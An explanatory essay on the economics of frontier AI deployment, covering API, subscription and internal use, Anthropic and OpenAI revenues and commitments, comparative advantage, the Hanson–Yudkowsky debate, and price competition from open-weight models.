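# Will companies keep deploying AI for profit as it grows far beyond human ability?

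## What does it mean to deploy AI for profit?

Deploying an AI model means putting it to use after training. Frontier companies, which have the strongest models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly do this by letting outsiders use their models. This business now brings in tens of billions of dollars a year. It developed around models that were useful but worse at most kinds of work than the people paying for them.

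People disagree about whether companies would keep selling AI if models became far better than humans at nearly everything. Some expect them to, much as the makers of engines and computers kept selling their products. Sceptics reply that competition would eliminate the profit, that a very capable model would be worth more to its owner than to any customer, that it would be too dangerous to sell, or that money would stop mattering. These objections apply to different claims, and people who argue about them often talk past each other.

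### How a company makes and runs a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, which are set during training. Software feeds the network an enormous amount of text, images or other data, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that later outputs are a little better. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

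Inference means running a trained model to answer a question or do a task. A company pays for training once per model, but pays for inference every time somebody uses the model. Both need compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, and a chip cannot serve customers and train a new model at the same time.

The boundary between the two has blurred somewhat. Developers used to improve models mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. According to the same report, more of the recent improvement comes from further training of existing models and from extra compute during use, which lets a model work through intermediate steps before answering. So the same model can perform quite differently for two users, depending on how much compute each can afford. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the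 forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies run their own models with something like 10,000 times the compute of ordinary users. That is a loose figure, but it means a company can sell a model and still, in practice, keep the strongest version for itself.

### Inside the company and outside it

External deployment means letting customers or the public use a model, directly or through a product. With internal deployment, only the company that made the model uses it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary on the European Union's AI law, notes that internal deployment can be temporary or permanent. Temporary internal deployment is routine. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it in 2023. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with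 strong hacking abilities, was available internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. If a model stayed internal permanently, outsiders might never learn that it existed.

Some developers instead publish their models' weights. Anyone with the hardware can then run such an open-weight model, alter it, or sell access to it without paying its maker. The maker cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Chinese developers largely work this way, as Stewart (2026) observes in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI.

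Other developers can copy some of a model's ability even if its owner keeps the weights secret. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, at a small part of the cost of developing the original. Because this requires only the outputs, any company that sells access to a model also gives its customers some of what they need to imitate it.

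### Seven ways to earn from a model

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, sorts the market by who uses the AI: businesses, consumers, governments, or the AI company itself. To judge whether sales will continue, it also helps to look at what the customer gets, which may be use of the model or only the results of its work.

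The simplest arrangement is metered API access. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back, and the company charges per token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A job in which the model reads 500,000 tokens of documents and writes 100,000 tokens of analysis would cost $8, half for the reading and half for the writing. Customers can pay double for output up to two and a half times as fast. The June version of the same model cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable* page.

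Consumers more often pay by subscription, or pay nothing and see advertisements. OpenAI does both with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion at the end of August, less than 200 days after the advertisements began. By early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was putting the rate at $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That figure is a full-year projection from recent revenue, which included the Cyber Monday shopping spike. The rate before the holidays, $2 billion, is probably the better guide.

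A company can also build the finished product itself. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wraps a model in software that lets it work for days at a time, planning a project, assigning parts of it to subordinate copies and checking the results. The customer buys something close to completed programming work, and Anthropic fills a role in the supply chain that another software firm might have filled.

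A company can also restrict access by selling only to buyers it has approved. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and everyone can use it. Organisations that want Mythos for defensive security work or biomedical research must apply. The company thus sells the same weights both openly and under restriction, which makes it harder to say whether it sells its best model.

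In each of these arrangements, someone outside the company gives the model work. A company can also keep the model to itself and sell what it produces, in which case buyers need no access to the model. Gertz and Kilcrease mention pharmaceuticals as a candidate product. Designs are another, since Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. These tests show that a model can produce saleable goods, but they don't show whether anyone can build a large business on them.

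A company can also profit from AI without selling a product, by using the model to trade financial markets on its own account and keeping the gains. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose efficient model shook technology shares in early 2025, began as a side project of a trading firm that was using AI this way.

The last way to earn money from a model is indirect. The company uses it to speed up research and hopes to profit from the next model. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* explains that this is attractive because skilled researchers are an AI company's scarcest resource, and a model that does part of their work eases the shortage without competitors seeing it.

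METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has estimated how much AI helps Anthropic's own research. It spent 11 weeks examining that research between August and October 2026, with access to internal performance data and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The speed-up could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. It seems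 safe to conclude that internal use is already worth something substantial to Anthropic, but how much is far less certain.

### Three claims that people run together

"AI companies will keep deploying for profit" can mean any of the following:

- Companies go on selling access to their best models.
- Companies go on seeking profit in some form, whether or not outsiders can use the models.
- Profit keeps its meaning, so that money still buys things the people who receive it want and could not simply get without it.

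A company might stop selling access to its best model because it can make more profit by using the model itself. Suppose a company trains a model that can predict tomorrow's share prices. If it sold the predictions to a thousand investment funds, they would all rush to buy the same shares, the price would jump within seconds, and the predictions would soon be worth very little. The company could keep the gain by telling nobody and trading on the predictions itself. Gertz and Kilcrease make the same point with a stock-picking model, saying that the lab might reasonably make the trades and sell no access.

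The idea that a company could profit from AI without selling access to it is not new in the industry. In 2019 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that the company had no plans to make revenue. He said that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return". OpenAI has since become one of the largest sellers of AI access in the world, which suggests that such early statements do little to bind companies, but the option he described is still available.

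Profit-seeking could also end while money kept its meaning. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form with a stated mission beyond the shareholders' return. Either might in principle use a powerful model for something that earns nothing, or a government might take control of one. Everybody else would still earn wages and pay rent. It is hard to see how profit-seeking could continue if money lost its meaning. If money bought nothing that a company's owners wanted, they would have little reason to pursue it, and any continued sales would need another explanation, such as habit or generosity.

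So evidence for one claim can be nearly useless for judging another. Rising API revenue is some evidence that companies will keep selling access to AI, at least at present levels of ability, but it has almost no bearing on whether profit would matter to the owner of a machine that could produce nearly anything. If a company shut its API, that would weaken only the claim about selling.

A fair reading of the claim about selling is that a company offers outsiders its best model, or something close to it, after a short delay and with safeguards that leave most of the model's ability intact. A stricter reading would already be false on most days of the year, because companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before release, and some of those models are stronger than anything on sale. Evidence against the claim would be a delay that keeps growing, or a strong model that the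 company uses for years and never offers.

### What "far beyond human ability" means

Three levels of ability matter here, and they would affect an AI business in different ways.

Chess programs surpassed human experts decades ago, and general-purpose models now outperform experts at some tasks across a wide range of work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these models' abilities "jagged" because a model may excel on a very hard test and then fail at something basic. People are still needed to catch these failures, and many of the people best placed to do so work for the AI companies' customers.

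Automated AI research means AI systems doing a substantial part of the work of developing better AI. Companies have tried to define when this begins. One of Anthropic's thresholds, which Pistillo quotes, is the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was aiming for an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. Research is only one occupation, but a model that is good at AI research helps to produce its own successor, which gives its owner a use for it that few customers could match.

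AI "far beyond human ability" here means superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work, from physics and programming to negotiation and running a company. This is a stronger condition than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Gertz and Kilcrease caution that all these terms describe what a system can do, not its effect on the world. A narrower system that automated enough valuable tasks might change the economy much more than an AGI that was adopted slowly.

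The models of late 2026 are well past expert level at many tasks, though nobody has demonstrated a superintelligence. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Models have also partly automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

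Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that a further threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, for "dramatic acceleration" of research, has probably been passed as well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the research-related abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure, so better tests may not settle the question soon.

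## Why might firms keep selling AI as they sold earlier technologies?

Frontier companies already use their models to speed up their own research, and they still sell access to nearly everything they make. People who expect this to continue usually give one or more of four reasons. Customers have things an AI company lacks. Someone has to pay for training and data centres. A company that held back would lose business to its rivals. And makers of earlier general-purpose technologies mostly sold them to everyone. Some of these reasons support continued profit-seeking better than continued sales of access.

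### The revenue so far

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) put its revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at $4.7 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue then rose to $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17.0 billion in the third, up from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Customers who were already buying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much as they did then.

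Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter, a profit of $974 million in the second and a loss of $567 million in the third. It blames the latest loss mainly on $5 billion of computing that it rented at short notice, plus a $2 billion charge for matching donations. Its net loss that quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on loans that lenders can convert into shares, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The charge grows as the company becomes more valuable, so it is weak evidence of whether selling AI is profitable.

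OpenAI has a larger audience than Anthropic, with 1.2 billion weekly users by its own count in September 2026. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had expected the two companies' combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it reached $100 billion a year in July. Subtracting Anthropic's share, estimated from its quarterly results, suggests that OpenAI's was very roughly $40 billion, though OpenAI did not report that figure.

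### What buyers have that an AI company lacks

A hospital has patients, their records, a licence to treat them and staff who know how it runs, all of which an AI company lacks even if its model has more medical knowledge than any of the hospital's doctors. The hospital can therefore do things with the model that the AI company can't do alone, so there should be a price at which both gain from a sale.

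Both sides can gain from trade even if the AI is better at everything, a principle economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in a month an AI company could either design 100 drugs or run 10 clinical trials, while a hospital group could design one drug or run five trials. The AI company is better at both jobs, but it gives up ten designs for each trial it runs, while the hospital group gives up only a fifth of a design. If the hospital group runs a trial in exchange for two designs, both are better off.

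The economist Robin Hanson thinks futurists tend to underestimate this kind of dependence. In late 2008 he debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, in a series of blog posts. One thing they disagreed about was how self-sufficient an AI project could become. Hanson argued that people picture space colonies, factories and AI projects as small, self-supporting tribes because humans evolved in such tribes. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but so do groups that trade, and he expected the trading groups to stay far ahead.

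Yudkowsky replied that comparative advantage, taken at face value, implies that nobody should ever be unemployed. People are unemployed partly because training them, supervising them and checking their work sometimes costs an employer more than the work is worth. Even explaining a task to a person might waste the time of an AI that thinks thousands of times faster.

This is a strong objection to relying on human labour, which becomes slow or unreliable by comparison as AI improves. It is a weaker objection to relying on licences, which keep their value for as long as the law requires them. Data and local knowledge seem less likely to keep their value, since a capable AI could collect them itself or pay for them once.

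The drug example is also limited, because the AI company in it buys clinical trials and supplies drug designs but never lets the hospital use the model. Comparative advantage predicts that the two will trade but doesn't specify which goods or services.

### Ordinary work and research

How much a company would give up by not selling AI depends on where most of AI's value comes from. If most of it came from research, a company could hope to capture much of it in its own laboratories. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued against that premise in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025).

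Erdil and Barnett begin with American growth figures. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. In official statistics, privately funded research and development (R&D) accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that. They add a similar amount for public research, which brings R&D's share to roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more and better equipment, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour, so the owner of a machine that could do any job would find much more paid work for it outside the laboratory than inside. A company that pays for research also keeps only part of the benefit, because others copy or build on the results.

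Erdil and Barnett also doubted that AI would automate research before other jobs. They reviewed 14 tasks in a medical scientist's work and judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. The others included handling tissue samples and running laboratory equipment. They argued that by the time an AI could do all of this work, it could do most ordinary jobs as well.

Erdil and Barnett argue that even research on AI, which needs no test tubes and improves the very thing that does the research, probably needs experiments as well as ideas. Experiments need chips, and ideas and experiments may be poor replacements for each other. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, an abundance of one input can make up for a shortage of the other indefinitely, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output. They cite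 an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value in the standard formula, and ideas and experiments counting equally at the start, an infinite supply of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would raise research output at most about fivefold.

The 0.7 estimate comes from factories, and Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. They were also reassured that automating parts of research had not yet caused a dramatic acceleration, but METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic makes that less reassuring now. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

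The growth figures also measure value to the whole economy, whereas a company cares about what it can keep. A firm that uses a discovery in secret loses much less of the benefit to imitators. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for R&D and $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. That research is meant to produce models for sale, so it doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett, but it does show that a company can spend most of its computing budget on research even when customer demand is enormous.

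The argument about wages is stronger. The world spends far more on wages than on research, and a company that wants a large share of that money has to get AI into millions of workplaces. Selling access is the fastest way anyone has found to do that.

### Fixed costs and long commitments

Training a model costs far more than running it for one more customer. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training and $2 on running each job. If it runs ten million jobs for itself, the average cost is $102 a job. If it runs a billion jobs, most of them for customers, the average falls to $3.

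This explains why AI companies want as many customers as they can get. It is a less convincing reason to keep selling an existing model, because the training money has been spent whatever the company does with it. A sensible owner would consider only what the model could earn from now on. Future bills are a stronger reason to keep selling, and AI companies have committed to some very large ones.

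By its November filing, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure and payable over about two decades. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of this is due within the next 12 months. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The signed commitments equal about 13 years of sales at the third-quarter 2026 rate of $68 billion a year.

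Commitments like these put pressure on a company to increase its revenue. Capacity is cheaper if the company books it years ahead, as Anthropic's experience with short-term rentals shows, but the company then owes much of the money whether or not anybody uses its models. Anthropic's customers have promised far less, with only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract in June, Kahn reports. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has to win the rest of its revenue as it goes along, and it told prospective shareholders, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

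Anthropic held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. That is about twice its commitments for the coming year, so it could survive a bad year but could hardly go a decade without income.

Still, these contracts oblige Anthropic to pay its suppliers, which it could do with trading profits, drug royalties or new investment instead of API fees. It could also use the data centres for internal research. A company might sign the same leases whether it planned to withdraw its best models or triple its sales, so the leases are poor evidence of its plans.

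Ordinary shareholders could not easily insist on sales either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the directors. The founders would control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a share that carries no right to profits.

### Rivals that would take the customers

If Anthropic stopped selling its strongest model while OpenAI and Google kept selling theirs, it would probably lose many customers quickly. It has already been cutting prices to keep and attract customers, and Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, reports that it spent over $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026. According to the market research firm Sacra, about 11,900 large customers provide 74% of Anthropic's revenue, so losing a few thousand of them could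 seriously hurt the company.

Competition pushes a company to sell something slightly better than its rivals offer, which could be well short of its best model if those rivals are far behind. Suppose its best model scores 100 on some overall measure of ability and the best rival product scores 80. The company can sell a version that scores 85, keep its customers, and use the stronger model privately. If the rival product scores 98, the company can hold back very little.

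Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about whether one project could get that far ahead. Hanson opened with an imaginary start-up called UberTool. It would sell a few minor patents, keep its important inventions to itself, and use each new tool to build better tools. It would emerge only when its costs were so low that it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan might work.

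The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who led a team in the 1960s that built computer tools partly to build better ones. In 1968 the team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later the team had lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small improvements as well as a few brilliant ideas, and that the small improvements come from a large community of builders and users.

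Hanson expected AI to go the same way, with many developers serving real customers, sharing standards, and trading parts and improvements. New technologies tend to start with many incompatible designs and then converge, after which anyone who starts from scratch falls behind. A single project would need a long run of private breakthroughs to pull far ahead of the others. Hanson calculated that 20 insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would make it about a million times as effective. He thought even that would be far from enough to take over the world, and he saw no sign of such a run in AI research.

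Yudkowsky thought it would be difficult for AI projects to trade improvements. AI systems with different designs store what they have learned in different forms, so a system can improve itself much more easily than it can make the improvement usable by a system with a different design. The benefits would mostly stay with the project that produced them. Once a system was good enough to do AI research, each improvement would also help it find the next one.

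He gave an example of how a tiny lead might then grow. Suppose that software copies of human researchers run at 10,000 times human speed, and one group finds a way to make them faster 50 minutes before its rivals do. Those 50 minutes give its researchers almost a year of thinking time, which they can use to find further improvements. In the ordinary computer industry, a comparable laboratory result is only interesting news, because using it requires building a factory.

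Yudkowsky also said that he would distrust any UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who believed in the plan wouldn't behave like that. Anthropic has made a stock market filing, so either it doesn't expect to pull far ahead, or it does but needs investors' money first.

Eighteen years later, the industry looks more like Hanson's picture. Several developers compete for the same customers, and distillation lets one model learn from another's answers whatever their internal designs, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's claim that learning would be hard to transfer. Hanson did less well on how AI would work. He dismissed as fantasy the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, and developers have since got remarkably far with something close to that. (He could fairly answer that the data is mostly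 human writing, and that he had said an AI would need to inherit a great deal of human knowledge.)

None of this really tests Yudkowsky's main mechanism, which depends on AI doing AI research. Such research has only recently begun to have measurable effects. Yudkowsky also argued that even if AI systems traded improvements with one another, human brains couldn't install them, leaving people like a country in which nobody can invest. The AI market might then be busy but exclude today's customers.

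### Electricity, computers and cloud services

Electricity companies sell power to bakeries and steelworks without running them, and IBM supplied computers to banks without becoming a bank. Amazon rents servers to Netflix even though it has a competing video service. Sam Altman has suggested that AI may in some ways resemble the transistor, which spread throughout the economy. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, interviewed in Farnam Street's *Benedict Evans*, calls AI only the biggest thing since the iPhone. If either comparison holds, one would expect AI companies to keep selling AI to other businesses.

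The most telling precedent may be that AI developers have already agreed to sell computing power to a rival. Google makes models that compete directly with Anthropic's Claude, and it has agreed to sell Anthropic about $121.3 billion of cloud computing. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, has agreed to sell Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing by 2029, according to Garfinkle. Chips are the scarcest input in the business, yet both companies chose to sell some of their capacity to a competitor when they could have used it for their own models.

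Some suppliers of earlier technologies did move into their customers' industries, and governments sometimes made them leave. The company that owned Boeing built aircraft and ran a large airline until Congress forced such groups to split in 1934. American electricity companies owned many of the country's tram lines, and a 1935 law pushed most of them to sell.

The bigger weakness in the analogy is that a power company didn't know how to run its customers' businesses. To sell bread, it would have had to hire bakers, learn the trade and compete with people who already knew it, and it would probably have done it badly. A company with a superintelligence would already have the expertise, and perhaps the management too, so much of what kept earlier suppliers in their own line of business would no longer apply.

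Computers are the closest precedent for AI, because engineers use them to design better computers, and computer makers still kept selling them. But people had to do much of the design work, and a company that kept its newest computer for itself would have gained only a modest advantage in building the next one.

### Why past revenue is weak evidence

The commercial record is short. When Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in early 2026, it had been earning revenue for less than three years, all of it from models whose mistakes people still had to catch.

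More years of strong sales would be only weak evidence that companies will always sell their best models. Suppose one person believes they will, and another believes they will stop once a model can run a research laboratory unaided. Both would have predicted booming sales in 2026. If the sales record was 95% likely on the first view and 90% likely on the second, someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now give the first a probability of 51%. Todd's scoring has the same limitation. It is a good reason to distrust people who keep predicting that demand will dry up, but it covers only demand for models that companies are still willing to sell.

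Yudkowsky made a more general version of this point about Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double every couple of years. The trend depended on human engineers thinking at human speed, so he saw no reason to extend it past the point where machines do the engineering. AI revenue likewise depends on buyers having no easy way to get the work done otherwise, and on sellers having no better use for the whole model themselves. Superintelligence could give sellers a better use for it even if buyers still had no easy alternative.

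Hanson answered that theories about unprecedented events are very easy to invent and very hard to check, so it is safer to rely on ideas that have worked in familiar cases. That is reasonable advice, but more than one familiar idea could apply here. Economists have studied firms that sell to everyone, and also firms that keep a valuable process secret and sell only what it makes.

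## Can AI sellers make a profit if several firms have equally capable models?

A product can be very useful and still earn its sellers little. If several companies offer equally good models and buyers don't care which one they use, any company can win customers by charging slightly less than the others. The price then tends to fall until it barely covers the cost of supplying one more unit, which for AI is mostly the cost of compute. Sellers would have almost nothing left to pay for training, and most of the benefit would go to users and the owners of the chips.

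### Two sellers and an open-weight model

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and uses $2 of compute per job, and customers would pay up to $50 for each job. A company with the only such model can charge close to $50. Then a second company trains one just as good. If the first charges $20, the second can charge $19 and take all the customers. The first can then charge $18, and both have a reason to keep cutting until the price is close to $2. At that price, customers are about $48 better off on every job, and each company recovers almost none of the $1 billion it spent on training.

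If there are only two companies, each knows that the other would match any price cut, so both may leave the price at $20 without discussing it. Each would then recover its training cost after about 56 million jobs. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) note in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that profits are often high in markets with few sellers, because customers have few alternatives.

Now suppose a third developer publishes the weights of its model. Any cloud company with enough chips can run it without having to recover training costs, and competition between these companies holds the price at about $3 per job. If this model is as good as the other two, nobody can charge much more than $3. If it is somewhat worse, so that customers spend an extra $5 per job fixing its mistakes, the original sellers can charge up to about $8. At that price, each needs about 167 million jobs to recover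 the $1 billion it spent on training, three times as many as before, even if no customer switches.

The technology analyst Nick Patience makes the same point about the real market in *Patience on AI* (2026), where he writes that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an early example, DeepSeek-V3, which performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly a twentieth of the price.

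Chip owners earn more in this example if chips become scarce. Suppose the compute for each job rises from $2 to $6. The companies running the open-weight model must charge about $7, so the original sellers can charge $12. Those sellers still make $6 a job, and the extra $4 goes from customers to whoever owns the chips.

### What GPT-5 earned

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have suggested that each of their models earns back its own cost, and that their companies lose money only because they are paying for the next one. Sevilla and colleagues, writing for Epoch AI, tested this on the "GPT-5 bundle", their name for everything OpenAI sold from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were its main models. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for individual models, so they worked from press reports and company statements. In March 2026 they raised their estimate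 of inference costs and lowered their estimate of marketing costs, which gave the figures below.

| GPT-5 bundle, August to December 2025 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6 billion |
| Inference, for paying and free users | $4 billion |
| Gross profit (revenue minus inference) | $2 billion |
| Staff, excluding research | $1 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administration | $0.2 billion |
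| Result before research | about zero |
| Research in the four months before launch | $5 billion |

Before research costs, the central estimate is a loss of about 5% of revenue, but anything from a 30% loss to a 10% profit is plausible. OpenAI also owed Microsoft roughly a fifth of its revenue under an old agreement, which probably made the result a clear loss.

The finances look much worse once research costs are included. At $2 billion of gross profit every four months, the bundle would have needed ten months to cover $5 billion of research, but OpenAI replaced it after four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months of GPT-5's release.

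Research costs can't be assigned precisely to one model, because GPT-5 drew on work for earlier models and some of the $5 billion will benefit later ones. Sevilla and colleagues also did the calculation with GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2, included, and gross profit came to about $4 billion by early 2026, against more than $7 billion in research costs. However, OpenAI spent 40% to 50% of its inference budget on users who paid nothing, so its paying customers were more profitable than the table suggests.

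The accounts fit the objection fairly well. The bundle earned a reasonable margin over compute, but a rival caught up before that margin could pay for the research. However, the accounts cover only one company in late 2025. Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 after paying for all its research, then made a loss in the third. So a leading company can cover its operating costs, including research, from sales, although none has yet done so for long.

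### How fast prices fall

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill had been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna could do as well for 0.04 cents a question.

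Prices fall fastest at the start. A task that costs $100 when AI can first do it costs about $34 three months later, but after two years the price falls by only about a third per quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, a company has to earn much of its profit from a new ability in the first few months.

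Profits don't have to fall with prices, because running the models gets cheaper too. If a seller cuts its price from $10 to $1 while its costs fall from $6 to 60 cents, it still keeps 40% of what it charges, and it will probably sell much more. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that cheap open-weight rivals are less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear, because the leading companies' own models are rapidly getting cheaper at any given level of performance.

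List prices have fallen much more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) matched about 21,000 posted prices to an ability scale built from benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. The price of a fixed level of ability fell by about 40% a year, though the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 59%. Zhu found no clear fall in that price in the first seven months of 2026.

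The two estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest model at each score, whereas Zhu looked at prices across the market. Zhu also measured prices per token, and a newer model may need fewer tokens for the same job. Zhu's results suggest that companies compete mainly by releasing better models at about the old price per token, rather than by cutting prices.

### If self-improving AI makes the models alike

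Sellers can charge a premium today because their models differ. Some people expect those differences to disappear once AI does most AI research, with each system helping to build a better one (recursive self-improvement). Companies buy similar chips and train on much the same public data. If every company's AI also keeps looking for better training methods, the argument goes, the companies should all end up with methods that work about equally well, wherever they started.

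Specialised products would not protect profits, since each company's AI could build those too. It could also write the software that runs models efficiently. The companies would have little left to compete on except cheap electricity and cooling, so investors who correctly predicted superintelligence might earn almost nothing from it.

A company could still profit if its rivals never caught up, or if it earned enough during a short monopoly to repay its investors. More worryingly, it could use that monopoly to gain political power that outlasted its technical lead. Private data, such as records of how users correct a model's answers, might also stay valuable, but the company would then profit from the data and sell the intelligence itself at cost.

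This argument holds only if AI capability has a ceiling that every company eventually reaches. A company that reaches it three months early can charge high prices for those three months, and then has the same product as everyone else. If the ceiling is very far away, the same company can stay three months ahead for years. Faster research makes that lead more valuable, because at twice today's pace of progress, three months brings as much improvement as six months does now.

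Nobody knows how far AI is from the limit of its capability. Even an ordinary slowdown in progress would also hurt the leading companies, because cheaper rivals would have time to catch up. Sellers of AI access therefore have more to fear from progress stopping than from it speeding up, at least while they lead.

The assumption about hardware is also doubtful. Google designs its own AI chips, and access to compute varies widely. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX owns in Tennessee. Two companies with identical software could still sell noticeably different products, because one could give its model more compute for each answer.

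### How close the open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index of ability. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be longer.

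It is unclear whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is shrinking. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, in which a closed developer jumps ahead with a new approach, such as training models to reason at length, and others work out how to copy it. They find that in each era, open-weight models took half as long to catch up as in the previous one. If that continued, a leader would soon have very little time to earn its premium, but there have been only three eras so far.

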